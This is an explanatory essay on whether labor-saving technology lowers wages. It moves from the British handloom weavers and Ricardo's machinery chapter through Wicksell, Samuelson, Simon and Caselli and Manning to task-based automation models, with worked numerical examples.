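Weavers and manufacturers told a parliamentary committee in 1835 that a weaver's weekly income could buy 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 and 103 pounds in 1818–1825, averaged across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The weavers had a reason to exaggerate because they were petitioning for help, but Wood's figures and the accounts of unsympathetic witnesses agree with their testimony.

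Power looms cannot have caused all of the fall in handloom weavers' pay. In 1820 factories employed only about 11,000 weavers, yet handloom weavers' pay had already fallen 59 percent since 1806. Tens of thousands of newcomers had joined the trade in those years, and competition among them probably explains much of the early fall. The power loom better explains why pay never recovered and why the trade then disappeared. Its share of cotton cloth production rose from 5 to 95 percent between about 1815 and 1845.

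Allen argues that handloom weavers' high pay brought the power loom into use. William Horrocks patented a design in 1802 that passed the shuttle through the threads 35 times a minute, against 65 for a good handloom weaver. The loom could compete only because factories ran for longer hours, employed women at lower pay and used a new machine to prepare the yarn. Allen estimates that a piece of printer's cloth, a standard fabric, sold for 300 pence in the weavers' best years. If their pay had stayed at its 1770 level relative to that of building laborers, the cloth would have sold for 245 pence, and a power loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to break even. Inventors did not reach that speed until around 1820, and Allen doubts that anyone would have paid for the extra years of development.

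Ricardo argued in 1820 that falling wages stop the spread of machines. This was true in Ireland, where men wove linen for about a shilling a day and manufacturers did not adopt the power loom until the 1850s, after famine and emigration had raised wages. In Lancashire, even very low pay could not protect the handloom weavers, because engineers kept improving the power loom. Its average speed was about 100 picks per minute by 1836 and 130 in 1842.

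Many weavers stayed in the trade long after their pay collapsed. Some refused to give up the independence of working at home, but most had few alternatives. Factories preferred to hire women and children for the looms and, before the 1820s, were not growing fast enough to absorb many people. Spinners displaced by earlier machines had been able to become weavers, but there was no booming trade for weavers to enter when the power loom displaced them.

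### Ricardo and Thompson

Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' misery probably helped change Ricardo's mind. He entered Parliament in 1819, served on a committee on poor relief, and said in his first speech that wages were too low to support the laboring classes. In August 1819, in the Peterloo Massacre, soldiers broke up a demonstration for political reform in Manchester, where handloom weavers were among the discontented. The evidence is circumstantial, because Acemoglu and Johnson cannot point to a moment when Ricardo drew the connection, and few power looms were working when he wrote the chapter.

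They find Ricardo's account incomplete because it leaves out who held power at work, so they turn to E. P. Thompson, the historian who wrote *The Making of the English Working Class* in the 1960s. Handloom weavers had chosen their own hours and worked alongside their families. In the factories they faced long hours, strict discipline and constant supervision. Fewer than a tenth of British men could vote before 1832, and the law restricted workers' attempts to bargain together. Factory owners in the same district, meanwhile, agreed not to hire one another's former employees. A worker in this position might gain nothing when his marginal product rose, because his employer could keep the increase.

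Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that workers share in the gains from machinery when they have the power to demand a share and the machinery comes with either new kinds of work or enough hiring in other industries. Their evidence is strongest for the cotton industry. Even factory workers' wages fell by about 10 percent between 1806 and 1820, and the industry's average wage, including weavers, fell by about half. They do not estimate how much of this fall was caused by employers' power, so its effect is hard to separate from those of crowding and new machines.

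### Why wages rose after 1840

Allen explains both the pause and its end by capital accumulation. In his model, better technology lets each worker do the work of more people, so the economy needs more machines, buildings and houses to employ that labor. He estimates that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor was only about 0.2 in 1810. Few industries could yet replace people with machines, and each new job in a growing town required housing and roads. Capital therefore became scarce as technology improved, and its owners received the gains.

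Those gains financed the recovery. Household budgets indicate that workers on average saved nothing, so in the model all saving comes from capitalists, who save about 20 percent of their profits, and landlords, who save about 14 percent of their rents. If profits rise from 20 to 40 percent of national income while rents fall from 22 to 10 percent, saving rises from about 7 to 9 percent of national income. The capital stock then grows faster until it catches up with technology, after which wages rise with output. The model leaves out cheap imported food, which Allen therefore regards as a secondary cause of the recovery.

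He also used the model to compare the effects of population growth, which Malthus blamed for low wages, and labor-saving technology, which Marx blamed. In the model, the pause almost disappears without population growth, because owners' savings no longer have to equip as many new workers. Without faster technical progress, neither output nor inequality rises. But the population grew as fast after 1860 as before, and wages still rose, which Allen attributes to the larger capital stock.

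Allen set the model to match the division of income in 1770 and 1860, and it reproduced the timing of the changes in between, which is evidence in its favor. However, Allen inferred the low elasticity of substitution from the same fall in labor's share that Crafts disputes. If the share barely moved, capital may not have been so scarce. Allen replies that the model works almost as well with Clark's wage series, though the shift of income away from labor is smaller.

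To explain why wages rose, Acemoglu and Johnson emphasize new kinds of work, such as the jobs in design, repair, maintenance and office work that railways and heavy industry created. By their own account, though, such jobs were not widespread until after about 1850, while wages began to rise steadily in the later 1830s. Some new work had appeared earlier. According to figures Crafts cites, the number of lower-middle-class families, which included many in newer occupations, rose from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, or from 8.6 to 15.4 percent of all families. Because this happened during the pause in wage growth, it cannot have been enough to raise the pay of manual workers.

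Acemoglu and Johnson also credit the spread of voting rights and trade unions. But Parliament gave many urban working men the vote only in 1867 and unions full legal recognition only in 1871, when wages had been rising for about thirty years. Labor's political power therefore cannot have started the recovery, though it may help explain why wages grew faster than output per worker between 1860 and 1900. Accumulation best fits the timing of the recovery, while new work and bargaining power are more convincing explanations for why the wage gains lasted.

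### A long pause and a permanent fall

The average British worker waited a long time for higher wages but suffered no permanent loss. Even the lowest of the wage series rises slightly between 1780 and 1840. Econlib's *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living* shows that the poorest 65 percent of the population received 29 percent of total income in 1760 and 25 percent in 1860, but income per person doubled, so their average income rose by more than 70 percent. Marx's reserve of the unemployed did not hold wages down indefinitely, and output never shrank as it does in Ricardo's example. The handloom weavers, however, did suffer a permanent loss. Someone who took up the trade at fifteen in 1805 was earning about a quarter of the 1805 money wage at forty, in 1830.

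Wages alone could not have shown in 1830 whether the pause would end, but profits and investment offered better clues. In Allen's account, the return on capital was rising and owners were investing a growing share of national income, so the shortage of capital was gradually correcting itself. Ricardo's example has no such correction because the capitalist spends all his profit.

The recovery also depended on the kind of capital owners accumulated. A mill owner who bought more looms had to hire more people to tend them, and a railway company needed drivers, porters and clerks. Saving therefore raised the demand for labor and, in time, wages. If the looms and railways had been able to run without people, the same saving would have added machines without raising the demand for labor.

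## Land, population and wages from Wicksell to Samuelson, 1901–1989

British wages recovered because owners saved and bought equipment that needed people to work it. The next stage of the argument centers on land, which saving cannot create. In 1901 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell applied the theory of marginal products to Ricardo's chapter and concluded that a machine can lower wages but not total output. The American economist Paul Samuelson replied in 1988 and 1989 that Ricardo had been right that a machine can lower both. They disagreed because Wicksell kept the number of workers fixed even when the wage fell below what people need to live, while Samuelson let it shrink.

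### Wicksell's ten estates

Wicksell set capital aside at first and imagined a country that produces everything with land and labor. Competition among landowners sets the wage at labor's marginal product, and Wicksell saw no reason why a method that raises total output must raise the marginal products of both land and labor.

His example has ten equal estates. Each employs 100 workers at 500 shillings a year and produces goods worth 100,000 shillings, of which the owner keeps half. One owner then switches from crops to livestock, uses haymaking machines, and needs only 50 workers. His output falls to 77,500, but his wage bill halves, so he keeps 52,500. If all ten owners followed him, the country's output would fall by 22.5 percent, much as Ricardo feared.

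Wicksell argued that the other owners would not all follow the innovating owner, because the 50 dismissed workers compete for jobs and bring the wage down. If each of the other nine estates takes on five of them, the first adds 500 shillings to that estate's output and the fifth adds 460, for a total of 2,400 from the five. When the wage falls to 450, it becomes profitable for the innovating owner to rehire the remaining five.

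| Shillings a year | Each estate before | Each old-method estate after | New-method estate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 105 | 55 |
| Output | 100,000 | 102,400 | 79,900 |
| Wages | 50,000 | 47,250 | 24,750 |
| Left for the owner | 50,000 | 55,150 | 55,150 |

Each one-shilling wage cut saves an estate 105 shillings under the old method but only 55 under the new one, so lower wages favor the old method. At a wage of 450, the two methods are equally profitable and no more estates switch. Everyone has a job, but at a tenth less pay, and total output has risen slightly, from 1,000,000 to 1,001,500. The owners have gained 51,500 and the workers have lost 50,000, so the owners could repay the whole loss and keep 1,500.

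The innovator gave up 22,500 of output to save 25,000 in wages, and the 50 people he dismissed produced 24,000 elsewhere. Output would rise with other numbers too, because an owner adopts a labor-saving method only if the wages saved exceed the output lost, and the first workers he releases produce nearly the value of their old wages somewhere else. Wicksell proved that the switching stops when total output has reached its maximum. Ricardo's chapter leaves out the fact that lower wages make the old methods more profitable.

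Wicksell thought that landowners could soften the fall in wages by spending their gains on luxuries, which would create work, but that this could hardly reverse the fall and would not help local workers if the luxuries came from abroad. He also denied that workers could avoid the problem by running the farms themselves. Each farm would still take the market wage as given and gain by using less labor, even though all workers lose when every farm does so.

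Wicksell saw something like his example in the Swedish forest districts of Norrland and Småland. When timber became more valuable, owners could earn more by planting trees on their fields, though a forest employs far fewer people than even a poor farm. He thought the switch probably raised the national product, but he still called it a grievous wrong that owners grew rich without effort while surplus labor forced wages down. He thought the country should change how it divided its income rather than restrict forestry by law.

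Wicksell did not expect most inventions to lower wages. When people find a use for coal, water power or barren land, the invention in effect adds to the supply of natural resources, and wages may even rise at the expense of rent. He was more worried about machines for sowing, harvesting and threshing, which replace people without bringing new resources into use. He suggested watching for employers who cut jobs without being forced to by rising wages, as a warning sign. He blamed mainly population growth, which left each worker with less land, for how little workers had gained from two centuries of progress.

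### Hicks and the dangerous kind of invention

In "A Case against Technical Progress?" (May 1932), Nicholas Kaldor also argued that an invention cannot reduce total output. The British economist John Hicks reasoned in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that firms adopt an invention only if it cuts their costs, so it frees resources that can produce something else, and total income rises once those resources have moved.

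In the chapter *Distribution and Economic Progress*, Hicks calls an invention labor-saving if it raises the marginal product of capital by a larger percentage than that of labor. An invention that raises the marginal product of capital by 20 percent and that of labor by 5 percent is labor-saving, yet it raises the wage. A labor-saving invention always lowers the labor share, but it lowers the wage only if it is so strongly labor-saving that it reduces the marginal product of labor.

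Hicks also argued that when wages rise relative to the cost of capital, firms look for methods that use less labor. Many of the methods they find are profitable only at the new, higher wage, so they slow its rise without reversing it. But a method that would have been profitable at the old wage too, if anyone had thought of it, can push the wage below its starting point, because employers will keep using it even after the wage falls that far. Hicks expected this mainly when invention reaches a large industry that has long kept to old methods, and he thought constant innovation in modern industry left few such industries.

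Hicks considered a fall in the long-run wage "extremely improbable," and expected any fall to be temporary because higher profits would lead to more saving and more capital. That is a good argument if labor and capital are the only inputs, as he assumed, but it is weaker for Wicksell's estates, where landowners collect the gain. They can use it to equip their workers better, but saving cannot create more land.

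### One corn economy, two results

An invented example can produce both Wicksell's result and Ricardo's. Suppose a country grows only corn, and its harvest equals the square root of the product of land and workers. With 100 units of land and 100 workers, the harvest is 100 units of corn. One more worker would add about half a unit, so the wage is 0.5. Workers receive 50 units and landowners receive the other 50 as rent, or 0.5 per unit of land.

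Someone then invents a machine that yields 0.6 corn per unit of land without workers. Landowners start switching to it, since land worked by people earns them only 0.5. The workers crowd onto the remaining land, which lowers the wage and raises the rent there. The switching stops when that rent reaches 0.6. By then the 100 workers are farming 69.4 units of land and producing 83.3, and the machines produce 18.3 on the other 30.6 units. As in Wicksell's result, the total harvest has risen, to 101.7, while the wage has fallen by a sixth, to 0.417.

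It leaves the population at 100, whatever the wage. Ricardo thought, as Malthus did, that population grows when the wage is above a subsistence level and shrinks when it is below. Samuelson (1988), in *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery*, restored this mechanism and showed that the net produce can rise while the gross produce falls, as Ricardo had claimed. He argued that Wicksell had wrongly assumed that an efficient economy could not produce less after a useful invention. Samuelson (1994), in *La Falacia Clásica Clásica*, later explained that Kaldor and others had also overlooked the change in population. Samuelson's argument does not need unemployment or wasted resources. The wage adjusts until everyone has work, and each year's output is as large as it can be for the people then alive, but there are fewer of them each year.

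If people in the corn economy need 0.5 to live, the population begins to shrink at a wage of 0.417. A smaller population would normally raise the wage, because each remaining worker would have more land. Here, landowners give the vacated land to the machine, which always earns them 0.6. Each remaining worker still has 0.694 units of land, so the wage stays at 0.417 until nobody is left.

| | Before the machine | Machine, 100 workers | Machine, 50 workers | Machine, no workers |
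|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.417 | – |
| Total wages | 50 | 41.7 | 20.8 | 0 |
| Total rent | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Harvest | 100 | 101.7 | 80.8 | 60 |

The harvest drops below its old level once the population falls below 96. Gross produce eventually falls from 100 to 60 while net produce rises from 50 to 60, an extreme form of Ricardo's result. The decline could take generations. In Samuelson's model, as Acypreste and Mollo describe it, a constant sets how quickly population responds to the gap between the wage and subsistence. If the population shrank each year by a tenth of the percentage gap, or about 1.7 percent, it would halve in 41 years.

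### Samuelson's robot

In a 1988 passage quoted in *Growth Effects of Additive and Multiplicative Robots alongside Conventional Machines* (Hoon, 2019), Samuelson gave the example of a robot that lasts one period and does exactly the work of one man. Suppose that such a robot costs 0.4 corn to build in the corn economy, and ignore interest. No employer will pay a person more than 0.4, which is less than people need to live. If the population stays at 100, landowners add 56 robots and the wage is 0.4. The harvest minus the cost of the robots is 102.5, which again agrees with Wicksell.

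If the population dies out, about 156 robots work the land and the harvest reaches 125. Half of it goes into building the next year's robots, and the other 62.5 is rent. The country grows more corn than ever, but its gross produce in Ricardo's sense, wages plus rent, has fallen from 100 to 62.5. The robots use up part of the crop they help to grow, as Ricardo's horses did.

Ricardo hoped that owners would save part of their gains and so create new jobs. Samuelson saw no guarantee of this, because owners may invest their savings in replacing still more people. According to Acypreste and Mollo, he warned that rapid saving could bring on "the euthanasia and genocide of human labor" and make rents rise faster. He also found no proof in Ricardo that workers would be worse off if the government banned machines that replace them.

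### Machines that save land

Samuelson defended Ricardo's conclusion but called one of the arguments for it a fallacy. Barton and Ricardo had blamed the conversion of circulating capital, which pays for wages and materials, into fixed capital such as machines. In 1994 Samuelson gave an example with four successive techniques for growing corn on 100 units of land, a subsistence wage of 1 and zero interest. Each technique replaces the previous one because it yields more rent, and the population adjusts until the wage returns to 1.

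| Technique | Capital it uses | Workers per 100 corn | Land per 100 corn | Population | Total rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Used up within a year | 33.3 | 33.3 | 100 | 100 |
| B | Durable machine | 16.7 | 33.3 | 50 | 200 |
| C | Used up within a year | 11.1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 216.7 |
| D | Durable machine | 33.3 | 16.7 | 200 | 333.3 |

The machine in technique B halves the population, as Ricardo would have expected. But technique C removes the machine and cuts the population by another third, while D introduces a new machine and multiplies the population by six. The population falls under B and C because they save labor, and rises under D because it saves land. Whether the capital is durable does not affect the direction of the change.

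An invention that saves labor can also raise wages if it makes each worker more productive. Samuelson showed that the outcome depends on how strongly employers respond to cheaper labor. Suppose an invention lets each person do the work of two. If a 1 percent fall in the wage leads employers to hire more than 1 percent more labor, the wage rises, and if they hire less than that, it falls. In the corn economy they hire 2 percent more, so the invention would raise the wage from 0.5 to 0.71. Samuelson noted that wages have risen alongside technical change since 1750, which suggests that inventions like the corn machine have not dominated so far.

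### Subsistence and the supply of land

Hansson (1983), in *Wicksell's Critique of Ricardo's Chapter “On Machinery”*, attributed the dispute between Ricardo and Wicksell to the difference between classical and neoclassical methods. On Samuelson's reading, Ricardo fixed the long-run wage and let the number of workers adjust, while Wicksell fixed the number of workers and let the wage adjust. *Professor Samuelson on Sraffa and the classical economists* (2007) calls Samuelson's interpretation of the chapter highly questionable, because it leaves no room for lasting unemployment. Ricardo did write of people thrown out of work and of a population too large for the funds that employ it. Samuelson's population mechanism therefore comes more from Ricardo's general theory of wages than from the chapter itself.

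The subsistence floor no longer describes rich countries well, and Acypreste and Mollo report a judgment that it was already inadequate for Ricardo's England. Today even low wages in rich countries are far above physical subsistence, families had fewer children as incomes rose, and governments support many people who cannot earn enough. If a machine lowered wages in such a country, the population would not shrink and push wages back up to a floor, so Wicksell's result would apply, with higher output and lower pay.

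The main problem is then how to divide income. Humphrey (2004), in *Ricardo versus Wicksell on Job Losses and Technological Change*, concludes from Wicksell's analysis that innovation benefits everyone if profit-sharing schemes accompany it. For workers whose wage had fallen below subsistence, Wicksell thought it better to let the wage fall and make up the difference, as English poor relief had done around 1800, than to forbid low pay.

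In the corn economy, for example, if the law requires a wage of 0.5, landowners can earn at most 0.5 per unit of land by hiring people, so they give all the land to the machine. The harvest falls to 60, and supporting 100 unemployed people at 0.5 each leaves the owners with only 10. If the wage instead falls to 0.417 and the owners pay each worker another 0.083, the supplement costs them 8.3 out of a rent of 60. Workers are as well off as before, and owners keep 51.7, slightly more than the 50 they started with.

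The other assumption, fixed land, also describes rich countries poorly if land means farmland. Farming is a small part of their output, and most other production uses buildings, machines and software, which investment can increase. Some economists, however, expect land, energy and materials to become the limit on production under AGI.

Whether the corn machine lowers the wage can depend on whether the supply of land is fixed. Suppose the machine needs one worker to tend every ten units of land. With land fixed at 100 units, the wage still falls, from 0.5 to 0.45. But if people could create more land at a steady cost of 0.5 a year per unit, they would do so until all 100 workers were tending machines on 1,000 units. Each worker's ten units would yield 6 corn, of which 5 would pay for the land, leaving a wage of 1, double what it was before the machine. If the machine needs no tending, however,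 the wage stays at 0.417 no matter how much land people add, because owners can always earn 0.6 per unit without hiring anyone.

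## Why wages rise when capital is freely supplied, 1965–2019

In the last version of the corn economy, the wage doubled because people could add land at a constant cost, which left labor as the only scarce input. Herbert Simon, a social scientist who helped found AI research, made a similar argument about capital in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965). He showed that if savers supply as much capital as firms want at a constant interest rate, better technology can only raise the wage.

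Few economists noticed Simon's proof. Caselli and Manning published a more general one in 2019 without knowing of it. The economist Joshua Gans pointed out the precedent on the blog Digitopoly.

### Simon's equation

Simon's economy has one good, such as corn, which people can either consume or set aside as capital. A firm that uses a unit of corn as capital must give it back after a year with interest, so the unit costs 1 + r, where r is the interest rate. Competition pushes the price of output down to its cost. Measured in corn, that price is 1, so

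w × a + (1 + r) × b = 1,

where w is the wage, a is the labor that goes into a unit of output and b is the capital.

Suppose a unit of output sells for 1 and takes 0.7 of labor and 0.4 of capital, and that interest is 10 percent. Capital costs 0.44 with interest, which leaves 0.56 to pay for 0.7 of labor, so the wage is 0.8. Someone then invents a method that takes 0.5 of labor and 0.5 of capital. At the old wage a unit now costs only 0.95, so firms that adopt the method make a profit of 0.05 on each unit and compete for workers in order to expand. Savers supply any amount of capital at 10 percent, so the competition raises only the wage, until it reaches 0.9 and the profit disappears.

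Inventions that save only one of the inputs raise the wage too.

| Method | Labor per unit | Capital per unit | Wage at 10% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| Saves labor only | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.12 |
| Saves capital only | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.96 |
| Saves labor but needs more capital | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 |

Wages can fall if the interest rate rises. With the last method in the table, the wage drops below 0.8 once the interest rate exceeds 20 percent. Simon thought technology could lower wages only in this way, through an invention that needs so much more capital that capital becomes scarce.

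Capital is almost certain to be scarce at first. With the old method, 100 workers use 57 units of capital to produce 143 units of output. With the new one, they use 100 units of capital to produce 200. Until owners have saved the other 43 units, firms compete for too little capital. Interest jumps to 33 percent, the rate at which the two methods cost the same, and the wage falls by a sixth, to 0.67. The wage stays there while owners save enough to move workers to the new method, group by group. When the capital stock reaches 100, interest falls back to 10 percent and the wage rises to 0.9. How long workers wait depends on how fast owners save. The example is a simplified version of Allen's account of Britain, where wages lagged until investment caught up with technology.

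The economic historian Robert Heilbroner reviewed the book in March 1966 and insisted that automation would eventually cause unemployment or a glut of goods. Simon replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that unemployment was below 4 percent after half a century of rapid progress, and that employment depended on economic institutions rather than technology. He expected average income to reach $14,000 a year in 1986, $28,000 in 2006 and $112,000 in 2046, and he trusted people to find sensible ways to spend it. The unemployment figure was a fair answer to Heilbroner, but it does not test Simon's equation, which assumes that everyone has a job and only the wage can change.

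### What happened to the horses

In his first chapter, Simon explains why horses lost their work. People breed and feed working horses only while the work is worth more than the cost of keeping them, so when engines reduced the demand for horses, the number of horses soon fell too. The number of people does not depend on employers in this way, so labor stays scarce as capital grows, and workers receive the gains from better methods. Samuelson's workers are like Simon's horses because their numbers shrink when the wage is below subsistence.

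The Nobel Prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief also used horses, but to make the opposite point. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that the role of people in production would shrink, just as tractors had reduced and then eliminated the role of horses in farming.

According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the railway cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from twenty-nine to one between 1830 and 1833, but new demand for horses elsewhere more than made up for such losses. In the United States, the number of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. Cities needed them to pull cabs, omnibuses and goods wagons. After cars and tractors arrived, the number fell to three million by 1960.

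Sixty years of rising demand thus did not guarantee another sixty. In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety*, the economist Brad DeLong observed that the usual reassurance to workers would have sounded just as convincing about horses a century earlier, when someone could have argued that scarcity would persist and that most horses would still have useful tasks.

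The comparison with horses holds for some kinds of workers. Handloom weavers lost their trade much as horses did, while the average British wage rose. Engines replaced horses but still needed drivers, so people gained from them. The comparison holds for labor as a whole only if machines can replace people in nearly everything they do. Adding capital could then multiply the supply of work, and labor would no longer be scarce.

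People could lose their work without hardship if they had an income from another source. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, expected AI to drastically reduce the need for human toil, and thought people should welcome this because most would rather spend their time on something else. People also have ways to secure such an income that horses lacked. Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2015), in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, pointed out that people can own capital, vote and revolt. Alaska's voters, for example, created a fund out of the state's oil revenues that paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014. Owning capital would not be enough to protect most people, because the poorest half of the population has generally owned little more than 5 percent of all wealth.

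None of these advantages raises the wage itself, but people's desire to deal with a person, such as a teacher, a coach or a bartender, often exists and might raise it. Brynjolfsson and McAfee reject the more common argument that work can't run out because human wants are unlimited. Demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century, but that growth didn't sustain demand for horses.

### Caselli and Manning's proof

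Caselli and Manning's proof for one good and one kind of labor shows clearly where each assumption matters. Output is F(L, K, θ), where L is labor, K is capital and θ is the state of technology. They also include materials used up in production, which drop out of the proof for the same reason capital does.

1. Under competition, firms add capital until the last unit produces just what it costs. That cost is the interest rate r plus δ, the fraction of capital that wears out each year. So the marginal product of capital equals r + δ.
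2. Under constant returns to scale, paying labor and capital their marginal products uses up the whole output. Workers therefore receive what remains after capital is paid for: wL = F(L, K, θ) − (r + δ)K.
3. Suppose technology improves a little, so that the same labor and capital produce an extra amount G. Firms also change their capital by a small amount dK. This changes output by the marginal product of capital times dK, and changes the cost of capital by (r + δ) × dK.
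4. By step 1, these two changes are equal and cancel out. The total pay of workers therefore rises by exactly G, and since the number of workers is fixed, the wage rises.

The new capital produces just enough to pay its owners, so everything the invention adds to the output of existing inputs goes to workers. This holds whether the invention saves labor or capital.

Suppose 100 workers and 200 units of capital produce 80 a year, and that interest and wear each cost 5 percent of the capital's value a year. Capital costs 20 and workers receive 60, or 0.6 each. An invention then raises output from the same inputs to 84. Capital is now more productive, so owners add 50 units. The first produces more than 10 percent of its value a year and the last exactly 10 percent, and together they add, say, 5.5. Output is 89.5, capital costs 25 and workers receive 64.5. Workers gain 4.5, slightly more than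 the 4 the invention first added, because most of the new capital produces more than it costs. This extra gain would be negligible if the improvement were tiny. The wage has risen by 7.5 percent even though the labor share has fallen from 75 to 72 percent.

### Several goods and several kinds of workers

The guarantee is weaker in an economy with many goods and many kinds of labor. Caselli and Manning prove that better technology raises the average wage as long as investment goods, such as machines and buildings, do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods.

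The gains from an invention are divided between workers and the owners of capital. Suppose owners have 100 machines worth 10 loaves of bread each and earn 5 percent interest, or 50 loaves a year. If an invention adds 10 loaves to the country's yearly output and lowers the price of a machine to 8 loaves, owners earn only 40 loaves at the same interest rate, so workers gain 20. If it instead raises the price of a machine to 13 loaves, owners earn 65, 15 more than before, and workers lose 5.

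A second result is that technical progress must benefit at least one kind of worker, whatever happens to the price of machines. Suppose that no wage rises by more than 5 percent, and that the price of bread rises by 8 percent, more than any other price. If labor is 40 percent of the cost of bread, that part of the cost rises by at most 5 percent and the rest by at most 8, so the total rises by at most 6.8 percent. Under competition the price can't rise by more than the cost, so an 8 percent rise is impossible. The same argument rules out any rise above 5 percent. So no price can rise faster than the fastest-growing wage, and technical progress makes at least some goods cheaper relative to that wage. If there is only one kind of labor, all workers gain.

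Everyone also gains if people can move freely between occupations. Pay then differs only to make up for longer training or unpleasant work, so all wages rise or fall together, as if there were one kind of labor. Caselli and Manning think this is a reasonable approximation over the long run, because occupations have grown and shrunk enormously while relative wages have changed modestly. But some workers, such as a weaver displaced at forty, may be unable to change occupations. Caselli and Manning suggest taxing the workers who gain to compensate those who can't move, which makes the robot tax Bill Gates had proposed unnecessary.

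In their 2017 draft, Caselli and Manning state that some groups of workers must gain. In the abstract of the published 2019 article, they make the softer claim that a fall in the wages of all workers is "unlikely."

### How each assumption can fail

Anyone who expects automation to lower wages has to reject at least one of the assumptions or describe a case the proof does not cover. The later debate over AI and wages is mostly about which assumptions will fail.

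| Assumption | How it can fail | Who then gains |
|---|---|---|
| Constant returns to scale | Land, energy or a mineral runs short | Owners of the scarce resource |
| Stable competition | New technology gives firms more power over prices | Owners of those firms |
| Investment goods do not become dearer relative to consumer goods | Technology raises the demand for machines faster than workers can build them | Owners and builders of machines |
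| Constant interest rate | Saving lags behind the demand for capital | Owners of capital |

The simple proof requires three of the four assumptions. The fourth, about investment goods, is needed only for the average wage when there are several kinds of labor.

Constant returns fail when there is a fixed factor besides labor. In the corn economy, the robot that cost 0.4 held the wage at 0.4. If a better robot costs only 0.2, the total pay of the 100 workers falls from 40 to 20, while the landowners' rent doubles from 62.5 to 125. The combined income of the fixed factors has risen, as it must, but landowners have gained more than the whole increase. Caselli and Manning suggest that the scarce factor could also be a rare earth used in robots. They consider it plausible that labor is the main fixed factor today, and they see a shortage of something else as a different argument from the usual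 warnings about machines.

Even without perfect competition, workers gain from better technology if firms charge a constant percentage above cost. They can lose if the technology raises that percentage. In Simon's example, producing a unit with the new method costs 0.95 at the old wage of 0.8. If the invention also allows firms to charge 5.3 percent more than cost, the whole gain becomes profit and the wage stays at 0.8. A larger markup lowers the wage.

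The result also holds if each firm has a large fixed cost, provided that new firms can enter the market freely and that fixed costs use labor and capital in the same proportions as running costs. Caselli and Manning left for later research the possibilities that technology changes fixed costs differently from running costs, or that it mostly helps the firms that are already the most productive.

They also construct a case in which more expensive machines lower the average wage. An economy with 90 bakers and 10 machine builders, who each earn 1 unit of bread a year, illustrates how. The builders can maintain a stock of 200 machines, which cost 2 units each, and the bakers produce 120 units of bread. With interest at 5 percent, the owners of the machines consume 20 and workers receive 100. An invention then raises bread output to 132 but makes machines so valuable to bakeries that their price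 doubles to 4. The owners now consume 40, leaving 92 for workers. Each builder's pay doubles to 2, each baker's falls to 0.8, and the average wage falls by 8 percent.

This fall depends on two assumptions, that bakers cannot become machine builders and that the invention helps bakeries but does not improve machine-making. Caselli and Manning concede that the second is not meant to be plausible, and cite evidence that investment goods have been getting cheaper relative to consumer goods.

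Their result for the average wage also assumes that rich and poor divide their spending among goods in the same way. When workers buy few of the goods that machines make cheaper, as in the Industrial Revolution, they gain less than a calculation using average prices would show.

The table omits full automation because the proof does not cover it. If firms could build robots identical to people, labor would no longer be a fixed factor. In a steady state with perfect competition, wages and the prices of all goods would fall to zero. Caselli and Manning call this total abundance and acknowledge that their method, which leaves out the transition, is not suited to it. Dividing a wage of zero by prices of zero gives no definite value, so the proof does not determine what an hour of work would buy.

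The remaining assumption, a constant interest rate, depends on how savers behave. If the interest rate rises, workers no longer get the whole gain, as they did in step 4 of the proof, because owners receive more on all their existing capital. In the economy with 200 units of capital, each percentage point added to the interest rate reduces workers' income by 2. The invention added 4 to the output of existing inputs, so a rise of more than about two points would leave workers worse off than before the invention.

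Caselli and Manning doubt that technology would permanently raise the interest rate. In most standard models, the rate depends on how impatient people are to consume and how fast the economy grows. They see no reason why machines would make people more impatient, and they compare economies that have stopped growing. Their argument is weaker if a technology permanently speeds up growth, because the interest rate is then higher in the same models.

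Autor and Kausik also assume competition and constant returns, but their results appear to conflict with Caselli and Manning's because the two papers treat the supply of capital differently. Autor and Kausik prove that for any given amount of capital per worker, there is one labor share at which the wage is highest, so automation that pushes the share below that level reduces pay. Caselli and Manning let capital grow until its return is back at the old interest rate, which rules out such a fall in pay.

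The economist Benjamin Moll commented under Gans's post that he was working with Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo on a model in which the result does not hold. In their model, savers supply more capital only if they earn a higher return on it.

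## Partial automation when capital or skill is scarce, 2012–2026

Simon, and later Caselli and Manning, proved that better technology raises wages if savers supply all the capital firms want at the old interest rate. Since 2012 several economists have built models in which machines take over only some of the work and many workers still end up with lower wages. In most of these models wages don't recover because capital stays scarce or costs more, but in a model from 2026 the cause is a shortage of experienced workers.

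### A small automation, step by step

Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model gives the conditions for wages to recover. In its simplest version, customers spend a fixed share of their money on each task, so the labor share equals the share of spending on tasks people do.

Suppose the labor share is 60 percent and output per worker is 100, so the wage is 60. Machines then take over 5 percent of labor's tasks at 10 percent lower cost. These tasks make up 3 percent of all production, so the labor share falls to 57 percent, which is the displacement effect. Saving 10 percent on 3 percent of production raises output by about 0.3 percent, which is the productivity effect.

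| | Before | Same capital | After capital has grown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share | 60% | 57% | 57% |
| Capital per worker | 100 | 100 | 114 |
| Yearly cost of using a machine | 100 | 108 | 100 |
| Output per worker | 100 | 100.3 | 105.8 |
| Wage | 60 | 57.2 | 60.3 |

At first firms want more machines than exist, so owners can charge 8 percent more for them, and the wage falls by about 5 percent. The high return attracts investment until owners charge the same as before the invention. By then capital has grown by 14 percent, and the wage is 0.5 percent higher than before the invention. The invention saved 0.3 percent of all costs, and owners earn the same return as before, so the whole saving goes to workers. Because workers receive 60 percent of income, their wage rises by 0.3/0.6, or 0.5 percent.

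The 5 percent fall is slightly overstated because it assumes that firms automate all these tasks at once. As machines become more expensive and workers cheaper, the 10 percent saving disappears and some firms keep their workers. The wage then falls by about 4 percent.

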